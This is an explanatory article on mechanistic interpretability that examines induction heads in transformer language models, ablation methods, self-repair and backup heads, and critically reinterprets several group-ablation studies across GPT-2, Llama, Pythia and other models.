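# Backup induction heads, self-repair and the limits of ablation evidence

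## Induction heads, ablation, and how a behaviour can survive a removal

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. It computes these scores mainly with two kinds of layer. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer such models by finding out which components produce which behaviour. Researchers often test a claim about a component by replacing its output with something that should not carry its information, running the rest of the model again and measuring what the model has lost. They call this ablation, or a knockout.

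Induction heads are among the few components whose workings researchers can describe step by step. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described them in two-layer models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then proposed that these heads account for most of in-context learning, the fall in a model's prediction error as the preceding text gets longer. They supported this with ablations in small models, but for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, they had no ablations and relied mainly on correlations. The results of removing induction heads are therefore important for judging the proposal, but they can be hard to interpret.

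### One repeated sequence, followed through the model

The six tokens *lamp river coat seven lamp river* are four random words followed by a second copy that stops after two words. The correct next token is *coat*. Ordinary English gives no reason to expect that word, so a model that predicts it must be getting it from the first copy.

Every position has a residual stream, a running sum that starts as a vector representing the token. Each head and each MLP adds its output to this sum, and later components read from it. Elhage and colleagues stress that the stream does no processing of its own. A component's output stays in the stream unless a later component adds the negative of it. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up.

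At position 3, the stream initially holds *coat* and nothing about its neighbours. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at position 3 now holds *coat* and, in different dimensions, the information that *river* came just before it.

The model predicts the next token at position 6, the second *river*. There the induction head, in a later layer, computes a query vector from the stream at position 6 and a key vector from the stream at each position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position receives. The keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 3 encodes *river* and matches the query, while the key at position 2, the first *river*, encodes *lamp* and does not. The head therefore attends to *coat*, at position 3. A separate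 pair of matrices in the same head determines what information it moves. These matrices copy the identity of *coat* into the stream at position 6, in a direction that raises the score of *coat* as the next token.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers because an attention score depends only on the residual streams at the two positions being compared. Without the earlier head's write, the stream at position 3 contains no information about *river* for the later head to match. Olsson and colleagues tested this by training one-layer models in which each token's key was a learned mix of its own key and the previous token's. These models developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack.

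GPT-2 may also be able to perform induction without the previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that an earlier head attends from the second *river* back to the first and copies the first one's position number, which the induction head then shifts forward by one. Ablating the previous-token head therefore need not stop induction in GPT-2.

In practice, researchers identify induction heads by behaviour. Olsson and colleagues test whether a head, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). Many rankings use only prefix matching. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) computes an induction score from 1,000 common tokens repeated once, by averaging the attention from each position *i* in the second copy to position *i* − *N* + 1, where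 *N* is the length of one copy. In the six-token example, *N* is 4, so the formula correctly matches position 6 with position 3. This score measures only where a head attends, so a ranking based on it can include heads that add little to the right answer directly. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying.

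The induction gain measures the behaviour as a whole. It is the drop in the model's loss (its prediction error) from the first copy of a random sequence to the second.

### Direct effect and total effect

The model outputs scores called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often track a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Here that could be the logit of *coat* minus the logit of *seven*.

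To get the logits at position 6, the model divides the final residual stream there by a normalisation factor, which grows with the overall size of the stream, and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The stream is a sum. As long as the normalisation factor stays fixed, the logit of *coat* is therefore a sum as well, up to a constant:

logit(*coat*) = sum over all components of (row for *coat* · component's output) / normalisation factor

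Each term is the direct effect of one component, which is what its output contributes to the logit without passing through any later component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define it as the change in the logit when they change the component's output and hold everything else at its value from the intact run. The total effect, which an ordinary knockout measures, is the change in the logit when they make the same change but let every later component respond.

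Direct and total effects can differ even without self-repair. The previous-token head writes at position 3, the prediction happens at position 6, and only attention can move information between positions. The head's direct effect on the prediction is therefore zero, while its total effect may be the induction head's whole contribution. McGrath and colleagues found that total effects were smaller than direct effects for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, even though a knockout removes a component's output and may also deprive later components of input they use. They removed whole layers on factual recall questions, not induction heads, but the result shows that components downstream of a removal can make up for part of it.

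A knockout also has to put something in the place of what it removes:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a batch of text.
- Resample ablation puts in the output that the component gave on another input.

### How the prediction can survive

Suppose that somebody ablates one induction head at position 6 and the model still predicts *coat*.

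A model may have several parallel induction heads that all attend to position 3 and write *coat*. If one is removed, the others carry on exactly as before. Whether the loss shows depends on the measure. In an invented example where *coat* and *seven* are the only candidates, three heads each add 3 to the logit difference, for a total of 9. Removing one head lowers the difference to 6, a loss of exactly what that head contributed. The probability of *coat* falls from 99.99% to 99.75%, and accuracy does not change. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found this kind of redundancy among the induction heads of a small trained model, and they warn against relying on knockouts alone.

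Alternatively, a later head may contribute more once the ablated one is gone. McGrath and colleagues saw this between attention layers and named it the Hydra effect. A backup head is one that matters little in the intact model but more when other heads are missing. The best-documented backup heads copy names in GPT-2 small and are not known as induction heads. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", three "name-mover" heads help the model predict *Mary* as the next word. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed those three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

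Alternatively, a later component may have been lowering the logit for *coat* all along. Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the simplest case in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. One component adds *x* to a logit, and a later one responds by adding −0.7*x*, which leaves a net 0.3*x*. Ablating the first component also removes the later one's response, so the logit drops by only 0.3*x*, although the first component's direct effect was *x*. The drop is smaller because the later component has stopped counteracting the first, not because another part of the model has replaced it. In a toy model by McGrath and colleagues, complete cancellation and complete takeover both give a total effect of zero, but the output stays at zero under cancellation and at its full value under takeover.

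The normalisation factor can change too. If the removed output pointed the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution counts for more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the logit of *coat* is 10 and the head contributes 1 of that. If the factor shrinks by 2%, the remaining 9 become about 9.18, so the knockout lowers the logit by 0.82 instead of 1, even if every other head and MLP does exactly what it did before.

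Self-repair is a change downstream of an ablation that offsets part of the lost direct effect. It includes heads whose direct effects grow, opposing components whose effects weaken, and rescaling. Parallel heads do not count, because they already did the same work as the ablated component in the intact model and simply continue doing it. Researchers can find parallel heads by measuring direct effects in the intact model, but a backup head may show no direct effect there.

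### The additivity test

One way to tell some of these cases apart is to remove two components separately, then together in the same run (a joint ablation), and compare the joint loss with the sum of the two separate losses. The numbers below are invented losses in logit difference.

| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Sum | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a backup for A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
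| A and B are independent | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A and B are in series | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| B is a counterweight to A | 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

A joint loss greater than the sum of the individual losses suggests backup, since each component compensates for the other's removal. A joint loss equal to the sum suggests independence. A smaller one suggests components in series, such as a previous-token head and the induction head that depends on it, where removing either stops the mechanism and removing the other does no further damage. Gong and colleagues define the pairwise interaction as the joint effect minus the two single effects, which gives 2.0 for the backup row, 0 for the independent row and −2.5 for the series row. For the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, they found that removing the three name-movers together with their eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as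 the sum of the individual effects.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the relationships between components as logic gates. Components in series behave roughly like an AND gate, backups like an OR gate and independent contributions like an ADDER. On the same name-copying task, the OR gates usually joined functions that were close together in the model's layers.

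The test can mislead in both directions. If removing two heads together lowers accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects, accuracy may just have no room left to fall. If removing either of two independent heads takes accuracy from 90% to 30%, removing both cannot lower it by 120 points.

Removing several heads together can do more damage than the sum of their single removals even when the heads work in parallel and none of them changes. With the three heads that each contribute 3 to the logit difference, removing one raises the model's loss by about 0.002, while removing all three raises it by about 0.69, nearly a hundred times the sum of the single increases. The same removals lower the logit difference by 3 and 9, which is additive, so the test is much safer on logit differences than on loss or accuracy. Even on logit differences, the counterweight row has a positive interaction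 of 1.4 without any backup. That case can be recognised because removing B alone improves the prediction and removing both does no more damage than removing A alone.

### What one small loss leaves open

Most knockout experiments report a single number, such as a drop of 0.1 in the logit difference, without a joint ablation. That drop could come from removing a head that does almost nothing, a head that does a great deal but has a good backup, or the backup itself while the main head is still in place. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, output derivative and single-ablation effect, so no score built from those quantities can distinguish them until the main head is removed. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, make the more general point that a component's measured effect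 includes interaction terms, which depend on the state of the other components. Ranking components one at a time can therefore miss a mechanism that only a search over combinations would find.

It is unclear whether other heads compensate when induction heads are removed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing the five top-ranked induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the induction gain across four models, and it describes the lowest figures as compensation. Rushing and Nanda remark, on anecdotal evidence only, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired. Both could be right about what they observed. A surviving gain of 96% is equally consistent with backup heads that contributed more after the removal and with other induction heads that worked in parallel with the five and did not change.

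## Removing induction heads one at a time and in groups

Most of the evidence on whether a model can do without its induction heads comes from experiments in which a researcher scores every head for induction, ablates the highest-scoring ones, and compares the damage with that from ablating other heads. Each step involves a choice that can change the result.

### Scoring and ranking the heads

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj and colleagues write the induction score, measured on a repeated random sequence, as

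*I* = 1/(*N* − 1) × the sum of *a*(*i*, *i* − *N* + 1), for *i* from *N* + 1 to 2*N* − 1

*N* is again the length of one copy, and *a*(*i*, *j*) is the share of the head's attention at position *i* that goes to position *j*. In the earlier example with a complete second copy, *lamp river coat seven lamp river coat seven*, *N* is 4, so *i* runs over positions 5, 6 and 7, and the matching targets are positions 2, 3 and 4. The last position is excluded because the first copy has no token after *seven*. A head that gives the three targets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention scores 0.8.

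Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, use a variant of the same idea to score heads. They draw 50 random tokens, leaving out the most common and rarest 4% of the vocabulary, and repeat the sequence four times. For each head, they average the attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences, and then average over five such sequences. They do not score copying because, they argue, heads with no special role in induction often copy well too. They warn that the score is a proxy, and that only studying a head's mechanism could confirm that it is an induction head.

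A ranking is useful only if the scores separate a few heads from the rest. In Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, Bajaj and colleagues report an average score of 0.34 with a standard deviation of only 0.05. Taken literally, that average means a typical head spends a third of its attention on the induction target. The two sets of scores can hardly measure the same quantity, and neither paper explains the gap. If the scores in the second study really are that flat, its ranking is little help in identifying which heads do induction.

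### Choosing a comparison

Removing any ten heads can harm a model, so the damage is hard to interpret without a control. For each top-ranked head, Crosbie and Shutova pick a random head from the same layer as a control. Depth matters because more of the model is downstream of an early head than a late one. Bajaj and colleagues match only the number of heads, drawing their random heads from any depth outside the top 300, so some of the difference between their two groups could be due to depth.

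A good test also tracks the model's loss on ordinary text. A model that can no longer copy a random sequence may have lost its induction mechanism, or it may be damaged more generally. General damage is much less likely if the loss on ordinary text barely changes. Crosbie and Shutova use a similar check on classification tasks, comparing accuracy with ten worked examples in the prompt to accuracy with none. For nearly every task, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more when the prompt contained examples. Removing random heads did not produce this pattern.

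### Single removals in small models

Researchers had reasons to distrust single-head removals before anyone described induction heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that Michel and colleagues removed heads from the language model BERT one at a time in 2019 and found that most of its 144 heads contributed very little. Kadem and Zheng note that redundant heads would look unimportant in such a test.

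For some of their small-model experiments, Olsson and colleagues used what they called a pattern-preserving ablation. They ran the intact model, recorded where every head attended, and then ran it again with those attention patterns fixed and the chosen head's output set to zero. This isolates what the head writes, but it also prevents later heads from changing where they attend, so it could not have detected a backup head that works by redirecting its attention. For the largest models, their correlational evidence included the finding that induction heads appear early in training, at about the time when in-context learning improves.

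Singh and colleagues show most clearly how removing a single head can mislead researchers. They trained a model with two attention layers and no MLPs on a matching task. The model sees two images, each followed by a label, then a third image that matches one of the first two, and must give the matching image's label. Guessing between the two labels gives 50% accuracy, and the trained model reached 99.99%. All eight heads in its second layer showed some induction-like attention, and Head 3 showed the strongest.

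Removing any one head other than Head 3 made almost no difference, and removing Head 3 still left accuracy at about 98%. Singh and colleagues then switched off every head in the second layer except one. Head 3 alone also reached about 98%, although the single-head removals on their own would suggest that no induction head matters much. The other heads did less well alone, roughly in line with how strongly each attended to the right label.

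Backup cannot explain this, because all eight heads are in the last layer and run in parallel, so none of the other seven could respond to the loss of Head 3. Their contributions stayed the same, apart from any rescaling by the final normalisation. Singh and colleagues also trained the model from scratch with only one working head in the second layer, once for each head. Every version learned the task, though somewhat later than the full model. The extra heads probably help the model learn faster, even though the finished model does not need all of them.

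The reverse test is hard to apply to a large language model because switching off every other head would leave the model unable to process its input. Researchers have instead removed more and more heads from large models, starting at the top of the ranking.

### Removing more heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova removed the top 1% and then the top 3% of heads by prefix-matching score, replacing each removed head's output with its average over 500 long text samples. These were about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and about 23 and 69 of the 2,304 heads in InternLM2-20B. In some of their tasks, the model sees a few examples and then has to label letter strings, using "Foo" for strings such as "X H X H" and "Bar" for random strings. Others use word pairs, where the pattern might be a fruit followed by an animal, and the two words in the test pair never appear together in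 the examples.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs in four classes, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

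Accuracies are in per cent. In every row, removing the top heads did more damage than removing random heads from the same layers. How the damage grew as more heads were removed varied a lot by task. On word pairs in Llama-3-8B, removing the first ten heads lowered accuracy by 3 points and removing the next twenty or so lowered it by another 27, which looks as if the model keeps working until too many heads are gone. On repeated letters in InternLM2-20B, removing the first 23 heads lowered accuracy by 15 points and removing the next 46 lowered it by only 1, although it could have fallen another 20 points before reaching chance. Removing the same heads produced the opposite pattern on that model's four-class task. Whether accuracy collapses suddenly after several removals therefore depends not only on the heads and their backups, but also on how much the task requires of them and how far accuracy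 can fall before reaching chance.

To check that the damage came from induction, Crosbie and Shutova also left the top heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. On repeated letters in Llama-3-8B, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% after full removal. In InternLM2-20B, blocking it in the top 3% did more damage than removing the heads, leaving accuracy at 61.2% rather than 72.5%. A plausible reason is that a head forced to attend elsewhere writes misleading information, while a removed head only writes a constant. These results are reasonable evidence that the heads matter because of where they attend, but they don't rule out other components performing the same function. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that targeted removal cannot in principle rule this out.

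On ordinary classification tasks, they measured how much ten examples improve accuracy over none. For Llama-3-8B on SUBJ, a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, removing the top 1% of heads reduced this benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads reduced it by 11.8%. The hate speech dataset ETHOS was an exception, where removing the top heads did not clearly do more harm than removing random ones.

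Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, reused these tasks with new data to compare removing one induction head with removing several. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and removed one to ten heads by setting their attention weights to zero. Removing one head had very little effect. They report that removing three or more reduced recall on the items that contained a pattern by 75 to 77 points on the letter tasks and by 53 to 63 points on the word tasks.

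Removing three heads may not be enough to cause the collapse. The paper's table gives nearly the same figures for removing the top 3% of heads, which is 31 heads, and its conclusion also puts the collapse at 3%. Both numbers are a small part of the model's 1,024 heads, but the difference between them matters a great deal for estimating how many spare heads there are.

Recall on pattern items is the share that the model labels "Foo". On the repeated-letter task with ten examples, removing 31 heads lowered recall on pattern items by 77 points but raised recall on items without a pattern by 14.5 points. Since the two classes are equally large, average recall fell by about 31 points. Much of the drop on pattern items came from the model shifting towards the answer "Bar", although Doan and colleagues also saw broken outputs as they removed more heads. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were smoother.

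Doan and colleagues also removed induction heads together with 250 "repetition neurons", MLP neurons in late layers that become more active when the model starts to repeat itself. Removing the neurons alone lowered recall with ten examples by 38 to 68 points, and removing both groups lowered it by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks. They infer that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. But if the neurons worked only through the heads, removing both should have lowered recall no more than removing the heads alone. The joint result fits better with two groups that contribute partly independently, although the full size of a joint effect cannot be measured this way because recall cannot fall below zero.

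### Copying a list with up to 300 heads missing

Bajaj and colleagues went much further down the ranking, to 300 heads, in base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In their first experiment, the model read 500 common words in random order and then one of those words again. They recorded the probability the model gave to the word that had followed it the first time, averaged over 5,000 shuffles.

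In the base version of Gemma-2-9b, that probability was 7.1% with no heads removed, 5.3% with 20 induction heads removed, and 0.2% with 30 removed. Again, the model seems to have spare heads that run out. However, the probability also fell in the random controls, to 2.2% at 30 heads and 0.5% at 100, by which point most of the behaviour had disappeared whichever heads were removed.

In most of the other models, removing random heads made copying more likely. Removing 100 random heads from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B raised the probability of copying from 0.10% to 0.93%. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some heads outside the top of the ranking compete with the induction heads or dilute their effect. If so, an ablation that happened to include those heads could make induction heads look less important than they are. The evidence is weak, because Llama hardly copied at all in this experiment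 and the random heads did not come from matched layers.

Their second experiment gives a stronger signal. The prompt contains short lists of letters, each followed by its repetition, and the model has to repeat a new list of 14 letters. The intact instruction-tuned models followed a letter with the next one on the list with a probability of 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.97 for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing 50 induction heads lowered Llama's probability to 0.28, compared with 0.90 after removing 50 random heads.

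Qwen showed a sharper threshold. Its probability was 1.00 with ten induction heads removed, 0.91 with 25 and 0.00 with 50. Removing 50 random heads made no difference, but removing 100 random heads reduced the probability to 0.00, whereas removing 100 induction heads left it at 0.25. The comparison with random heads is therefore informative at 50 heads but not at 100.

A drop in few-shot accuracy after removing a head is also hard to interpret, because models may learn from examples through function vectors as well as induction. Bajaj and colleagues cite several works suggesting this, including *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt. A function vector is an internal representation of a task, such as "give the opposite of this word", which certain heads write into the residual stream. A head could both attend to earlier matches and help write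 such a vector. Removing it would take away both contributions, so the drop in accuracy would not show which one mattered for the task. Repeated random tokens are a better test for induction because the only task is to copy.

### Five heads and a community of thirty

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang tests group ablations on prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and averages over 32 prompts. The induction gain *G* is the drop in loss from the first copy to the second. In GPT-2 small, the loss falls from 12.61 to 0.21 nats, so the gain is 12.40 nats. An ablation that reduces the gain to *G*′ has destroyed a share of 1 − *G*′/*G*.

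Wang first removed the five heads with the highest induction scores. He then removed a larger group that he had found without looking at behaviour. He used the model's weights to calculate how closely the directions each head writes to match the directions each later head reads from. He linked pairs with unusually close matches and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, the previous-token head L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) and two of the three name-mover heads from the name-copying task.

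For each group, he replaced every head's output with its average over prompts and positions, then compared the damage with that from five random groups with the same number of heads in each layer as the original group. He measured loss on ordinary text, using a sample from the Pile, a large public text collection.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Induction gain destroyed | Median for random groups | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
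|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| The other 24 heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.21 |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 0.51 |

Removing the community from GPT-2 small raised the loss on the second copy of the sequence from 0.21 to 11.76, close to the 12.41 on the first, so the model gained almost nothing from having seen the sequence before. Removing random groups of the same size had very little effect, and removing the community only modestly harmed performance on ordinary text. This is strong evidence that the community contains most of what GPT-2 small needs for induction.

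### What "redundant" means in this result

Wang concludes that the members of the community outside the top five carry "redundant machinery" that the usual ranking misses, because removing the whole community destroys more than the total destroyed by removing each part separately. That is true if he divides the community into three parts. Removing the five induction heads destroys 60.8%, removing L4H11 destroys 1.9%, and removing the other 24 heads destroys 13.5%. These add up to 76.2%, while removing the whole community destroys 94.7%.

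If the community is instead divided into two groups, the comparison reverses, and the separate effects add up to more than the joint effect. Removing the five induction heads destroys 60.8% of the gain and removing the other 25 heads destroys 72.9%, a total of 133.7%, compared with 94.7% when all 30 are removed together. An ablation can hardly destroy much more than 100% of the gain, so the joint effect had to fall short of that total whatever the heads were doing, and the shortfall by itself proves little.

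The 72.9% result is more informative. These 25 heads matter more than the five induction heads do, even with all five still in place, and backups should not behave that way. They look much more like heads that the induction heads depend on. That would also fit Wang's method, which links heads when one can read what the other writes. It never directly links two heads in the same layer, because neither can read the other's output, so it is better suited to finding heads that supply input to others than heads that do the same job in parallel.

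The redundancy in the three-way division lies mostly between L4H11 and the other 24 heads. Removing L4H11 alone destroys 1.9% and removing the other 24 destroys 13.5%, or 15.4% in total, but removing them together destroys 72.9%. Other heads may also supply the induction heads with information about the previous token, so that the model can lose L4H11 or the others but not both. Singh and colleagues found something similar in their small model, where each of three previous-token heads was enough to lift at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. GPT-2 might also be using the position-based route that Olsson and colleagues described. Wang names no other previous-token head in the community and reports no separate results for the 24 heads, so it is hard to say which explanation is right.

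As in the earlier example with three parallel heads, even this excess can arise without any head taking over from another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of the right token are 8.9 in the intact model, that removing L4H11 lowers them by 7.6, and that removing the other 24 heads lowers them by 10.4. The loss is ln(1 + e^−log-odds). Removing L4H11 reduces the log-odds to 1.3 and raises the loss by about 0.24 nats, or 1.9% of the gain. Removing the other 24 heads reduces the log-odds to −1.5 and raises the loss by 1.7 nats, or 14%. If the two reductions simply add, removing all 25 heads brings the log-odds to −9.1 and raises the loss by 9.1 nats, or 73%.

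Those are almost exactly Wang's results, and all the effects in this example are additive. Real predictions will vary more, but the calculation shows that his results can be explained without self-repair. Measuring the correct token's logit instead of the loss would help settle the question.

The result for the 24 heads is also uncertain. Removing them destroyed 13.5% of the gain, compared with a median of 5.6% for five random groups of the same size, but removing one of those random groups destroyed 36.1%.

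MLP neurons also support induction, and ablating only attention heads leaves them in place. Wang ranked the neurons of GPT-2 small by how closely their outputs match what the five induction heads read. Removing the top 100 destroyed less than 1% of the gain, while removing the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of all neurons, destroyed 19.5%. Removing matched random neurons destroyed 0.1%. Many of the strongest neurons are in layer 4, the same layer as head L4H11.

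### The same test in six models

Wang repeated the experiment in five more models. In three of them, some of the top five induction heads fell outside the community, so the table shows the damage from removing all five and from removing only those inside it. The community's two parts are its top heads and the rest of its heads. All results are percentages of the induction gain.

| Model | Heads in community | Top five heads | Top heads inside | Rest of community | Sum of the two parts | Whole community | Random heads, same layers |
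|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 133.7 | 94.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 93.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2-large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 102.0 | 103.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 164.2 | 101.3 | 97.1 |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 18.5 | 92.1 | 110.6 | 86.2 | 27.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 35.7 | 96.9 | 132.6 | 97.1 | 90.5 |

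(Wang drew new random groups for this comparison, so the control for GPT-2 small differs slightly from the earlier 1.9%.)

In GPT-2 small, GPT-Neo, Pythia-160m and Pythia-2.8B, the damage from removing only the top heads plus the damage from removing only the rest of the community is greater than the damage from removing them all together. Wang notes this overlap. The additivity test predicts the opposite for backups. In all four models, removing the rest of the community causes most of the damage even when the top heads are left in place.

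GPT-2-medium is the best candidate for compensation. Removing its top five heads destroys only 4.7%, removing the rest of the community destroys 75.4%, and removing the whole community destroys 93.4%, 13 points more than the sum of the two. GPT-2-large shows a smaller excess of about 5 points, but its totals are above 100% and hard to interpret. Wang associates the compensation with greater size, but size alone cannot explain it, because Pythia-2.8B is the largest of the six models and removing its top five heads destroys 41.3%. Five heads are also a much smaller share of the heads in GPT-2-medium than in GPT-2 small, so more parallel induction heads may be left after the removal.

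The low percentages also make the damage look smaller than it is. In GPT-2-medium, removing the five heads raised the loss on the second copy from 0.20 to 0.62, which means the geometric mean probability of the right token fell from 82% to 54%. In GPT-2-large, the loss rose from 0.24 to 0.59, and the probability fell from 79% to 55%. Those are large drops for removing five heads out of several hundred. They are only a few per cent of the gain because the gain is measured from the model's performance on random tokens, and the model can copy much less reliably while still doing far better than that.

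A direct test for backups would remove the five heads first and then look for other heads that have become more important, as Gong and colleagues did for induction in eight models. Wang's ablations do not include this test.

### When a group is too large for a fair control

Larger groups are harder to match with a separate control group. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, including more than half the heads in each of 17 layers. A random group with the same number of heads in each of those layers must include some of the community's own heads. Wang's control groups contained 222 of them, and removing these groups destroyed 90.5% of the gain, compared with 97.1% for the community.

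He also removed 443 random heads from outside the community, at any depth, and this destroyed only 2.9%. The model can therefore lose more than two fifths of its heads, all from outside the community, and still copy almost perfectly. But these heads are distributed differently across the layers from those in the community, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of community membership from that of depth. The 90.5% result also shows that removing about half of the community, together with a similar number of other heads, does nearly as much harm as removing all of it. The experiment therefore gives little support for the community's exact boundary.

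Removing GPT-2-large's community of 184 heads caused general damage, raising the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, compared with 0.51 in GPT-2 small. The loss on the first copy of the random sequence, where there is nothing to copy, rose from 12.56 to 14.73. The loss on the second copy was higher still, at 15.77, which is why the share of the gain destroyed exceeded 100%, at 108.5%. Removing random groups of the same size destroyed between 20% and 24%. The ablation certainly eliminated induction, but it also removed much of the model's ability to predict text. The only evidence it provides of a special connection between these heads and induction is the difference between their effect and that of the random groups.

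GPT-Neo fails the test even with a small community. Removing the community destroyed 101.3% of the model's induction gain, the second-largest loss among the six models, but removing 32 random heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1%, and removing 32 from outside the community at any depth destroyed 63.5%. Wang attributes this to an unusually fragile residual stream, in which a single dimension holds 43% of the variance, and he treats the model as a caveat instead of as evidence.

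## Measuring how much of a removed head is repaired

Removing groups of heads shows how much of a behaviour a model loses, but not whether the remaining heads changed what they do. Testing for that change requires measuring what the other components contribute before and after the removal. The earliest studies to do so looked at name-copying heads, whole layers, and attention heads in general. None focused on induction heads, so their results may not fully apply to them.

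### How the backup name-movers came to light

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the discovery in *Interpretability in the Wild*. (The lead author is Kevin Wang, not the Richard Zhe Wang who removed communities of heads.) They wanted to explain how GPT-2 small handles the name-copying prompt from earlier, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is *Mary*, not *John*, the name that appears twice. Over 100,000 such prompts, the right name's logit was higher than the other name's by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

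Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that affect the final prediction without going through other attention heads. L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 raised the logit difference the most. They called these heads name-movers because they attend mainly to the correct name and copy whichever name they attend to. To check the copying, they computed what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name-movers L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to names but lower their scores.

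Wang and colleagues removed the three name-mover heads by replacing their outputs with averages taken over sentences that had the same grammatical structure but three unrelated names. These averages preserve the information for later components that a name belongs in that position, but not which name. Removing all three heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, although it should have destroyed the answer if those heads produce it.

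To find out why, Wang and colleagues repeated their search for influential heads with the name-movers removed. Several heads that had barely affected the answer before were now the main contributors. The researchers kept the eight strongest that they had not already assigned another role, using a 2% cut-off that they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name-movers.

These eight heads did not all behave alike in the intact model:

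- L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 already behaved much like name-movers.
- L10H2 and L11H9 attended equally to both names and copied both.
- L11H2 attended more to the first *John* and favoured that name, which is the wrong answer.
- L9H7 attended to the second *John*. The paper's main text describes it as copying that name, while its appendix describes it as writing against it.

"Backup" therefore covers heads that normally do quite different things. Rushing and Nanda add that on more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names even when nothing has been removed. These heads are inactive on this particular task, but they do not serve only as backups.

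Two of the eight heads, L9H0 and L9H7, cannot have responded to the knockout, because they are in the same layer as the earliest name-movers and receive the same input whether or not those heads are working. Their output cannot change, but its measured effect can still grow, because the search by Wang and colleagues includes effects that pass through later MLPs and the final normalisation, both of which can change. In the terms used here, these two are closer to parallel heads than to heads that take over.

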